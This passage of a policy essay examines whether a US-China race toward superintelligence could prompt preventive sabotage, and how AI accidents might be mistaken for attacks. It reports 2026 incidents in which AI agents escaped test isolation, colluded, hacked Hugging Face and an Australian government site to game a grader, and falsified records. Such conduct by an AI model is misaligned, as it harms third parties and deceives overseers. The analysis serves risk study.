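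The rival could also prevent the war with a modest promise of slightly more than 10 in the next decade, if the first state believed it. The first state does not hate its rival or overestimate its own strength. It attacks because nobody can enforce the promise, which is why the proposals for demonstrating restraint matter so much.

Governments have attacked in worse circumstances than this. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of what he calls strategic desperation. An American oil embargo was draining their reserves, and they expected to be weaker if they waited. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might plausibly feel the same way if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

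### The RAND study

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this theory to AI. RAND later published a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the study's framework has four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival would make extreme demands without fighting. The table gives examples from the wider debate about AI.

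| Variable | What would make an attack more tempting | What would make it less tempting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AI systems build their successors, and a lasting gap opens within months | Factories and armed forces take years to use what AI invents |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The rival depends on a few large data centres | The rival has spare sites and can rebuild |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker can hide its role | The rival has nuclear weapons and would probably identify the attacker |
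| Expected conflict | Leaders believe that a stronger rival would dominate them | Leaders expect to live with a stronger rival or to catch up |

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

The second finding reverses the usual assumption that the state that is behind would attack the leader. One possible reason is that a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state that was behind would have to guess. AGI might make sabotage easier for the leader and retaliation less frightening. The leader could also tell itself that it was protecting the world from a careless competitor, the motive Tan calls the saviour premium.

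If this is right, a large lead is less reassuring than supporters of racing suggest. They mostly worry that China would attack an American project that was about to succeed. But once it had succeeded, the United States would have its own reason to attack China's project.

The United States was in a similar position between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. Its arsenal was small at first, and another world war would have been very unpopular. It also did not know that its monopoly was about to end, so it could not go to war to save it. The Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949.

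### What leaders believe about AI

According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will be rapid, and that the first state's advantage will last. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders take AGI seriously. A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology will expect to have time to catch up.

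So far there is little sign that either government is considering an attack. Some Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, and Mazarr describes American officials who assume they are ahead and can stay there. Mueller adds that China may prefer to let the Americans go first, steal what they learn, and put the technology to better use. A preventive attack would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively use an AGI owned by a private company.

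These beliefs could change quickly. Mueller assumed that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and that governments, armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. The first assumption looks much weaker after the progress of 2026, though the second may still hold. In the same volume, Brundage argues that the usual reasons for doubting that states will strike first are less convincing for AI. The superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build diplomatic contacts, whereas AI might transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. He expects competition to encourage states to assume the worst about a rival's capabilities and intentions.

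Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if leaders believe their chances have improved, because few political aims would justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis that began for some other reason, in which each side fears the other is about to strike. Rapid progress in AI would make those fears worse, so the two views are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Uncertainty about AGI could encourage an attack or prevent one, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which summarizes a study that draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation. Leaders who cannot rule out the worst may feel strong pressure to act, but they may also hesitate to take a great risk against a danger of unknown size and timing.

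Clark calls this a trap for anyone who advises a government, because officials who understand how powerful AI may become are better prepared for it but also more likely to consider attacking a rival. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, but admits that the US government has little influence over such claims compared with the companies that make them to attract investors.

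Officials who believe that AI will bring military dominance have a reason both to race and to attack. If they instead believe that nobody can control superintelligence, they have no reason to race towards it, but they may still want to stop a rival who is less worried. Educating both governments about loss of control should therefore reduce the risk of war more than educating only one.

### Lessons from attacks on nuclear programmes

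Governments have faced similar decisions about rivals' nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s American officials discussed ways to stop China from getting the bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised the problem in Moscow with Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting together. President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. In RAND's terms, some officials had expected a small Chinese arsenal to cause only a modest shift in the balance of power, and bombing to have a high cost and only a temporary effect.

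Israel decided differently in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it began operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and had no good way to retaliate. Afterwards Saddam Hussein greatly expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam try harder to build one.

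The attacks on Iran's nuclear programme began with sabotage. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. American estimates of how long the bombing delayed the programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Hendrycks and Khoja use the American campaign against Iran's programme as an analogy for MAIM because the campaign aims to stop a project before it succeeds.

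The analogy supports them on one point, which is that some governments are plainly willing to use force more than once against a technology they fear. But Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the countries that attacked them, and neither had a nuclear weapon. China in 1964 was the closest of the three to a great power, and the United States did not attack it. An American attack on Chinese AI, or the reverse, would resemble bombing the nuclear weapons programme of a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which no country has yet done.

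The three cases also differ from AI in that none of the attackers thought an Iraqi, Iranian or Chinese bomb might escape its owners' control and destroy the attacker by accident. A government that feared this from a rival's superintelligence would have a stronger motive than any of these attackers had, though it might not be able to do anything useful about the threat.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

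A saboteur first has to know which project is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons in AI Frontiers that this will be hard. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress towards superintelligence, progress may come in sudden bursts, the work may spread across many laboratories, and the spying needed to follow it may cause alarm.

The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the first problem. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Satellite photographs of data centres do not reveal improvements in algorithms. Arnold wants intelligence agencies to monitor algorithms, model designs, training data, talent and energy as well as hardware, though he doubts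 that even this would be enough.

He distinguishes between two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China collecting advanced chips and conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence, when China was preparing a national cloud service. That kind of mistake raises the risk of interstate conflict. American spies might also miss a powerful new type of model until it was too late, which would leave a dangerous project running, with its risk of accident or domination.

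Some invented figures show how hard it is to avoid both. Suppose that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has started an intelligence recursion. Spies would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years when nothing was happening. If they raise the alarm, the chance that the recursion is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1),

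which is about 32 per cent. Roughly two alarms in three would be false. If the spies could reduce the rate of false alarms from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 83 per cent.

A frightened government might attack even on the weaker evidence. Let *M* be the harm from failing to attack a real recursion and *K* the harm from an unnecessary attack. If an attack would work, it makes sense when the chance that the recursion is real exceeds *K*/(*K* + *M*). The more a government fears superintelligence, the larger it will consider *M* and the lower this threshold will be. A government that considers *M* nine times as bad as *K* would attack whenever that chance exceeded 10 per cent. In the example, it would attack after every alarm, although most of the alarms would be false.

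Hendrycks and Khoja blame such mistakes on the race itself, not on MAIM, and expect lax security at most laboratories to help spies. That may be truer of American laboratories than of Chinese ones. Arnold points out that China faces fewer legal limits on watching its own people, so American spies would find its laboratories harder to penetrate. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, and foreigners can learn a good deal from them.

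A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to make its programme look slower than it is. A rival that discovers the deception may stop believing honest reassurances too. Better spying carries its own risk, because an agent who can tell whether a laboratory has begun recursive self-improvement may also be able to steal the method.

### Whether there would be enough time

Even good intelligence won't help an attacker if it arrives too late. The attacker needs time for its spies to notice a recursion, for its leaders to believe them and agree on a response, and for the sabotage to take effect. Abecassis fears that the recursion could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years.

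If a saboteur needed two months to find evidence and one month for the remaining steps, it would have three months to spare in a recursion that lasted six months. If the recursion lasted three weeks, the saboteur would still be looking for evidence when it ended. Nobody knows which case is more likely. Six months is reasonable if progress slows at some point, for example because AI researchers have to wait for experiments or new chips.

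A government could save time by preparing its sabotage in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that military cyber units need little justification for this, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their normal work. But prepared sabotage can be dangerous in peacetime, because a state that found hostile software in its data centres would not know whether it was there as a precaution or whether an attack was about to begin.

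A government could also decide in advance to respond automatically to certain signs, a possibility Arnold mentions in passing. This would avoid the delay while leaders decided, but it would also remove the kind of judgement that Stanislav Petrov exercised in 1983. An automatic response would be reckless if there were two false alarms for every true one, as in the example above.

A state could instead act earlier, while a rival's project is still far from superintelligence. It would then have plenty of time, but less evidence that the project is dangerous and a weaker excuse for attacking it. Other countries would probably see an early attack as aggression. Mazarr and his colleagues doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point to start one.

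### How much a saboteur would have to destroy

Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is correct, the threat to stop a rival's AI by force isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja think the task is smaller, because a saboteur could concentrate on the very large data centres that the most advanced AI needs and ignore the rest of the industry.

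Which of them is right depends on how easily a developer can move its work. If a country had 100 units of AI computing power and its most dangerous project used 10, a saboteur that destroyed the project's data centre would leave the other 90 intact. The government could then resume the project by taking 10 of those units from consumer services. To prevent this with certainty, the saboteur would have to destroy more than 90 per cent of the country's AI computing power, a task that starts to resemble the one Mazarr describes. The task would be much smaller if most of the remaining chips were in places too small or too poorly connected for such research.

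Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to become less dependent on single sites. Training could spread across distant data centres, and a military project could move underground. A recursion might also need less concentrated computing power than training a large model from scratch, if it consisted mainly of many AI systems doing research in parallel.

The supply chain is a narrower target. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Brundage writes that American companies design most advanced AI chips, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands do much of the rest of the work. But a rival could keep using the chips it already has. Cutting off new ones would also harm countries that had no part in the dispute, and perhaps the saboteur's own AI industry.

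The scale of an attack also affects the risk of escalation. Mueller thinks that nuclear forces strongly discourage large attacks on infrastructure, and that crippling the American AI industry by physical attack would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. Nobody would expect a nuclear response to a small enough attack, but neither side can be sure how small that is. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may not achieve much. A saboteur may therefore be unable to stop the project without risking war.

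Recent history gives some support to the view that a limited attack need not lead to nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with drones it had smuggled deep into the country, a raid Fearon cites as an example of what smuggling can achieve. The targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had already been at war for years, so Ukraine did not have to fear starting one. If the United States or China attacked one of the other's data centres, that might start a war.

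Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might make sabotage even less attractive by committing in advance to massive retaliation, hardening its data centres, and keeping rivals guessing about its progress. They call this risky but think it is not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear agreement on red lines. The plan's obvious flaw is that a rival unable to see the programme or stop it by limited means would have to choose between submitting and launching a much larger attack. The plan would also leave nobody outside the United States able to intervene if the Americans were losing control of their AI.

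Cyberattacks would avoid many of the problems of missiles, but their results are hard to predict. Fearon argues that widespread hacking could be a mild force for peace, because military planners who cannot tell whether an enemy has already penetrated their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. This would apply to a plan to disable many AI sites at once, but it would do little to discourage an attack on a single laboratory.

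A state may also prefer stealing a model to breaking it. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that theft is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is less likely to start a war than a missile strike and may remove the reason for one. But it is probably the worst option for accident risk, because the original project keeps running and a second government gets a system it did not build and may not know how to control.

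### How long the damage would last

Even successful sabotage might not have a lasting effect. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could rebuild destroyed data centres and move training elsewhere in the meantime. The researchers would keep their knowledge, and the model itself would survive if they had stored a copy elsewhere. An attack would therefore be most useful before a dangerous model existed. Afterwards, it could limit how many copies the developer could run, but it might not destroy the model.

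The usual reply is that MAIM only has to delay a project, and that a saboteur can strike more than once. Suppose each round of sabotage sets a project back two months, and the saboteur manages one round every six months. The project then does four months of work in every six, so a year's work takes 18 months. That delay is useful, but the target learns from each attack. If better security cut the setback to two weeks per round, the same work would take only about 13 months.

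Stuxnet fits this pattern. It was a technical success against one of Iran's best-guarded sites, but it also gave Iran a reason to look for the next worm. Physical attacks have a mixed record. A bombed facility takes longer to replace than a crashed computer, but Iraq responded to the loss of a visible reactor by building facilities that were harder to find. If AI developers responded in the same way, each attack would make the next recursion harder to detect, and sabotage could become less effective with repeated use.

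Recovery from sabotage also affects accident risk. Researchers who are set back six months may not spend the delay on alignment. Their government may demand that they make up the lost time, which gives them a reason to skip tests. Sabotaging a data centre could also destroy the records and monitoring tools that help people understand a system, while copies of the system survive elsewhere. The delay would make AI safer only if both sides used it for safety research, and a government that has just been attacked is unlikely to cooperate on that.

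### Iran's attack on data centres in the Gulf

Iran attacked large commercial data centres in 2026. After the United States and Israel began a new war against it on 28 February, Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at targets around the Gulf. On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to an Amazon site in Bahrain to damage it.

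Amazon confirmed structural damage and a loss of power. Water used to put out the fires also damaged some of the equipment. The company said it expected a prolonged recovery because the damage was physical, and it advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Iranian media claimed that the attack in Bahrain was deliberate and related to the role of such sites in supporting enemy forces. Amazon's account does not confirm that the site played this role.

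The attack shows that large data centres are exposed and slow to repair. Iran put them out of action with drones, without using advanced missiles or demolishing the buildings. Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates among three groups of data centres so that customers can keep working if one group fails, but the drones disrupted two of the three at once. The arrangement guards against fires and power cuts in one place, but an attacker can choose to hit several, much as the break-up of the bomber at Goldsboro defeated several safeguards together.

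This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that AI development is vulnerable. It also raises a difficulty for one of Mueller's protective measures, keeping spare computing power in allied countries. Spare sites are useful only if the same enemy cannot easily reach them, and some allies are much closer to the enemy than the United States is.

However, the attack is a poor test of MAIM. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the data centres it hit housed ordinary cloud services. They were in third countries without nuclear weapons. Customers could move their work elsewhere, so the damage may have made little difference to AI research in the United States. Most importantly, Iran was already at war, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting one, as a government considering a peacetime attack on a rival's AI programme would.

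The case better fits Mueller's warning that states may attack AI facilities in wars that have nothing to do with AI, such as one between the United States and China over Taiwan. Each side might hit the other's data centres to weaken its economy or armed forces. If one side's laboratories were close to superintelligence at the time, its enemy would have a military reason to strike them and would no longer be deterred by the fear of starting a war, which is the main obstacle to preventive sabotage.

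## What AI incidents show about accidents, and how an accident can look like an attack

Iran deliberately hit the Gulf data centres with drones. In the same year, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the computers of an American company and the Australian government, although nobody had told them to. Neither incident came close to a catastrophe, so estimates of the chance of a catastrophic accident still rely mostly on expert judgement.

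### What researchers and forecasters expect

In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The table compares that survey with Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–13 survey of about 170 experts and with a 2022 forecasting tournament that included "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Typical answer |
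|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5 per cent (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The chance that people's inability to control AI causes such an outcome | 10 per cent (median) |
| Experts, 2012–13 | The chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is bad or extremely bad | 31 per cent (mean) |
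| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3 per cent (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 per cent (median) |

Only the second question is mainly about accidents. The others also cover misuse and war, and the 31 per cent includes outcomes that are merely bad on balance. The first two answers can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different groups of researchers, and the wording alone may have doubled the answer.

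Researchers also disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. About 15 per cent of those invited took part, so the sample may not represent the field.

The superforecasters had months to debate the question with the specialists, but the two groups' views barely moved closer. The superforecasters' record on AI is poor. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard by then. The superforecasters may still be right about extinction, but their low figure is less reassuring because they underestimated the speed of AI progress.

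The disagreement is large enough to change what a government should do. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint is stable when the risk exceeds 1 per cent. A government that applied the specialists' 3 per cent to its own race would hold back if its rival did, and one that applied the superforecasters' figure would not.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task by themselves, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation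 that evaluates AI systems, describes these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of its software. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network.

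The apparent motive was to pass a test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to check their methods. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the cheating would have succeeded without the attack.

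METR also found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 that had already been using the message board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined in anyway. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but might help the others.

METR examined roughly 1,300 agent records and found that agents had made false entries in at least 96. The false entries it found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning behind them concerned the automatic grader rather than human investigators. METR could not rule out larger falsifications, which would be harder to spot, and it had to rely on often unreliable AI systems for much of the analysis.

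OpenAI staff had missed earlier signs. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to one of these tests but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over an internal system, and they took the system offline. The tests resumed two days later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among its main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way.

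One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot". The attack supports one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control, which is that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire more resources. The agents were only trying to pass a test, yet they obtained passwords, internet access and control of other people's computers. The attack also weakens the hope that developers will notice in time.

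The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The damage was limited, and most of the activity ended when OpenAI's test runs did. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes the protections in its commercial products would have flagged the attack. But an intelligence recursion would take place inside a laboratory, probably with unreleased models like the one that led this attack, so safeguards on only the public versions would not help much.

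The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents have also broken out of their test environments to cheat. We can't turn this count into a probability of catastrophe because we don't know what fraction of small failures would become large ones in more capable systems.

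### Does competition make accidents more likely?

There is some direct evidence that competition between companies weakens safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, which supports Brundage's point about shorter testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it made little sense for one company to bind itself this way while competitors pressed ahead. This is the clearest case because the company itself gave competition as a reason.

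However, companies need reliable systems whether or not they care about humanity's future. Few businesses would pay for an agent that attacks strangers' computers. Accidents can also harm the developer. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, and of models derived from it.

The argument is sound for faults that customers notice and dislike, but some dangerous traits also attract customers. OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, but in July the obstacles included the barriers meant to contain the model.

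The developer also bears only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose a safety test would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the developer 2,000 and everyone else 5,000. The test is worth 20 to the developer and 70 to everyone, including the developer. If the delay costs the developer 10, it runs the test out of self-interest. If a close competitor raises the cost of delay to 30, it skips the test. In this invented example, the developer's need for reliability protects the public until competition becomes intense.

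A government can end a race among its own companies by making them all run the same test, so that none falls behind by being careful, but it cannot impose the test on companies in rival states. The fear of losing to those companies is also an argument against requiring the test at home. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of steps that would "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

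State rivalry may therefore increase accident risk mainly by discouraging governments from restraining the race between companies. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence about the companies themselves. An administration that disliked regulation might have rejected it even without a Chinese rival, and nobody has compared accidents in countries that are racing with those in countries that are not. The missed alert of 27 June may be unrelated to either race, since a company without competitors can also misjudge a warning.

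### The breach in Australia

On 23 September 2026, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website without permission. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. Albanese was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly when he made the announcement, and Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week.

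TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI test. In ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese says the agent kept meeting blocks and found a way around them. It reached non-public files on a medical statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had seen totals and file names but that there was no evidence it had opened patients' records. Albanese added that the agent might have affected three other government sites.

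Government systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI discovered it in August while reviewing its models' behaviour after the July attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay.

Unlike the company attacked in July, the victim in June was a government, which can answer hostile acts with force. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the columnist Cory Alpert writes that the June case raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts by AI "without a political decision behind them". The prospect is older, and the agents in July had already attacked the company without anyone ordering it.

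The breach did not cause an international crisis, partly because Australia is an ally of the United States and the data were not sensitive. It also helped that Australian officials learned of the breach and its explanation together, from OpenAI, so they never had to guess who had attacked them or why.

### If the victim had been a rival state

Suppose the agent had entered a Chinese government server instead, and Chinese officials had noticed before OpenAI did. They would have seen an intruder get past repeated blocks, open files that were not public and leave new files behind. Spies do all of these things, and so do people preparing for sabotage.

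Investigators can often trace an intrusion to the machines involved. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI system, which helped the two companies connect their cases. But a government would also need to know whether a person had ordered the attack, and most of the evidence on that would be in the developer's own records.

The target might offer a weak clue that an intrusion was an accident, since few spies would risk exposure for medical spending totals. But an AI agent sent to answer a harder question might enter the systems of a defence ministry or a power company, and a skilled attacker might start with a dull, badly protected system to reach a more important one. Clumsiness would also be a weak clue, because spies make mistakes too.

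METR's work shows that outside investigators may need extensive access. Its two investigators and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records that included the agents' reasoning. They revised their findings substantially as OpenAI provided more data. An American or Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to give investigators from the other country the same access. Even if one did, the investigators would know that agents had falsified some records in July and that a government could falsify others.

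A simple denial would do little to settle the matter, because a guilty government would also deny it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate. An American government would call it an accident in 95 per cent of real accidents and in 80 per cent of deliberate attacks. After hearing this, the officials should still put the chance that it was deliberate at

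(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95),

or about 56 per cent. Once such accidents become common, the claim will be more believable, but it will also be a better cover story for governments that want to attack.

An accident can also affect a crisis before anyone discovers it. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks might lead a state to enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. An AI agent that got into a military network by accident could have the same effect without either government knowing it was there. If officials found it during a dispute over Taiwan, they might have only hours to decide whether it was the start of an attack.

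In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, advises officials to ask whether a proposal treats people, AI systems or a combination of the two as the relevant actor. The same question would be useful in a crisis, because retaliating against a government would not stop an AI agent that had already escaped human control.

Governments have made this kind of mistake with older technology. In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 of its crew. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, and the United States was at war with Spain by the end of April. In 1976 a study led by the US admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that heat from a coal fire had probably set off the ship's own ammunition. Historians still dispute the cause, and the United States had other reasons for war. No AI accident has yet led to a crisis between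 rival states.

### Other links between accidents and conflict

A state that fears sabotage will keep its AI programme secret, and the secrecy may hide safety problems. Earlier weapons programmes provide evidence of this link, such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. For AI, the link is still mostly conjecture, because no government is known to run a secret programme to build superintelligence. The July attack shows that important information can get lost even without such secrecy. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp what this meant. Strict limits on who may know what would make such failures more likely, and outsiders such as METR might never be given access.

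Sabotage could also damage the safeguards that keep an AI system under control. Nobody has reported a case, but an episode on 19 July makes the idea more plausible. Agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. An AI system inside a laboratory might similarly use a foreign saboteur's hidden way in, so sabotage meant to slow the project down could make a loss of control more likely.

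Fear of a rival's accident could become a reason to attack. This is part of the argument for MAIM, but no government is known to have attacked an AI programme for this reason. The incidents of 2026 might make such an attack easier to justify, because a government could point to a real case of a leading laboratory losing control of its agents without noticing. They might also make other governments suspect that the accident was only a pretext.

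A state could also blame its own accident on a saboteur. If a training run failed or an agent damaged a power station, the people in charge would have a motive to accuse a foreign enemy, and a government already expecting sabotage would be inclined to believe them. The evidence for this comes from outside AI, including the sinking of the *Maine* and the bear that an American guard mistook for a saboteur in 1962. A state could also mistake sabotage for an accident, as Iranian engineers reportedly did when they blamed faulty parts for some of the damage Stuxnet caused. MAIM would make both mistakes more dangerous, because it relies on states recognizing sabotage as a warning.

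### What an incident hotline could do

The United States and China had not held an official dialogue on AI for two years before the talks agreed in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. In September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents, which is meant to help fill the gap. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

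Nuclear agreements offer useful precedents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. In 1986 the Soviet Union did not admit the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days after it. Within months, governments agreed on a convention for early notification of nuclear accidents.

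A prompt warning is more convincing than a denial because an attacker usually has more to lose by warning its target than by denying the attack. In the example above, suppose the American government would warn China before China noticed anything in 70 per cent of accidents, but in only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. A warning would then lower the Chinese estimate that the intrusion was deliberate from 60 per cent to about 18 per cent. The effect would weaken if attackers learned to send false warnings.

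The government must know about the accident before it can send a warning. The table shows how long this took in 2026.

| | Hugging Face | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | Not before OpenAI reported it |
| OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

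On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were affected. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials might have sincerely denied any involvement that day and had to correct themselves three days later. After a firm denial, the Chinese government would have had good reason to doubt the correction.

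A hotline could even make an undetected accident look more like an attack. If China expects a warning after 70 per cent of accidents, silence is evidence that the intrusion was deliberate. In the example, silence would raise China's estimate of the chance of a deliberate intrusion from 60 to about 82 per cent, although the Americans might be silent only because they had not yet noticed the accident. A government that joins such a system therefore needs to monitor its laboratories closely, or at least make clear how much it can't see.

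Companies would also have to tell their own governments quickly, but they have reasons not to. A report may bring lawsuits or bad publicity, or reveal weaknesses that others could exploit. OpenAI said it waited to inform Australia because it was still checking the facts. That is a good reason to delay a final report but not a first warning, in which a company could simply say that an agent had entered a foreign system and that an investigation had begun.

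The two governments have not yet settled what they must report. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House used the term "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI incidents". EconoTimes reported in November that the threshold for an alert was still unclear. Officials may start to ignore the alerts if the threshold is too low, but a breach like the Australian one might never qualify if it is too high.

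A hotline also works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues recommend "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, suggesting that regular contact between officials might make refusal less likely.

A notification channel would do more to prevent a war than an accident, but it might help contain an accident. If an agent copied itself to computers in another country, the authorities there might be the only people able to shut those computers down, and they would need to know what to look for. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations within a day once they compared the stolen passwords each had found. States could agree in advance which technical evidence their specialists would exchange, so that they would not have to negotiate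 this while deciding whether they were under attack.
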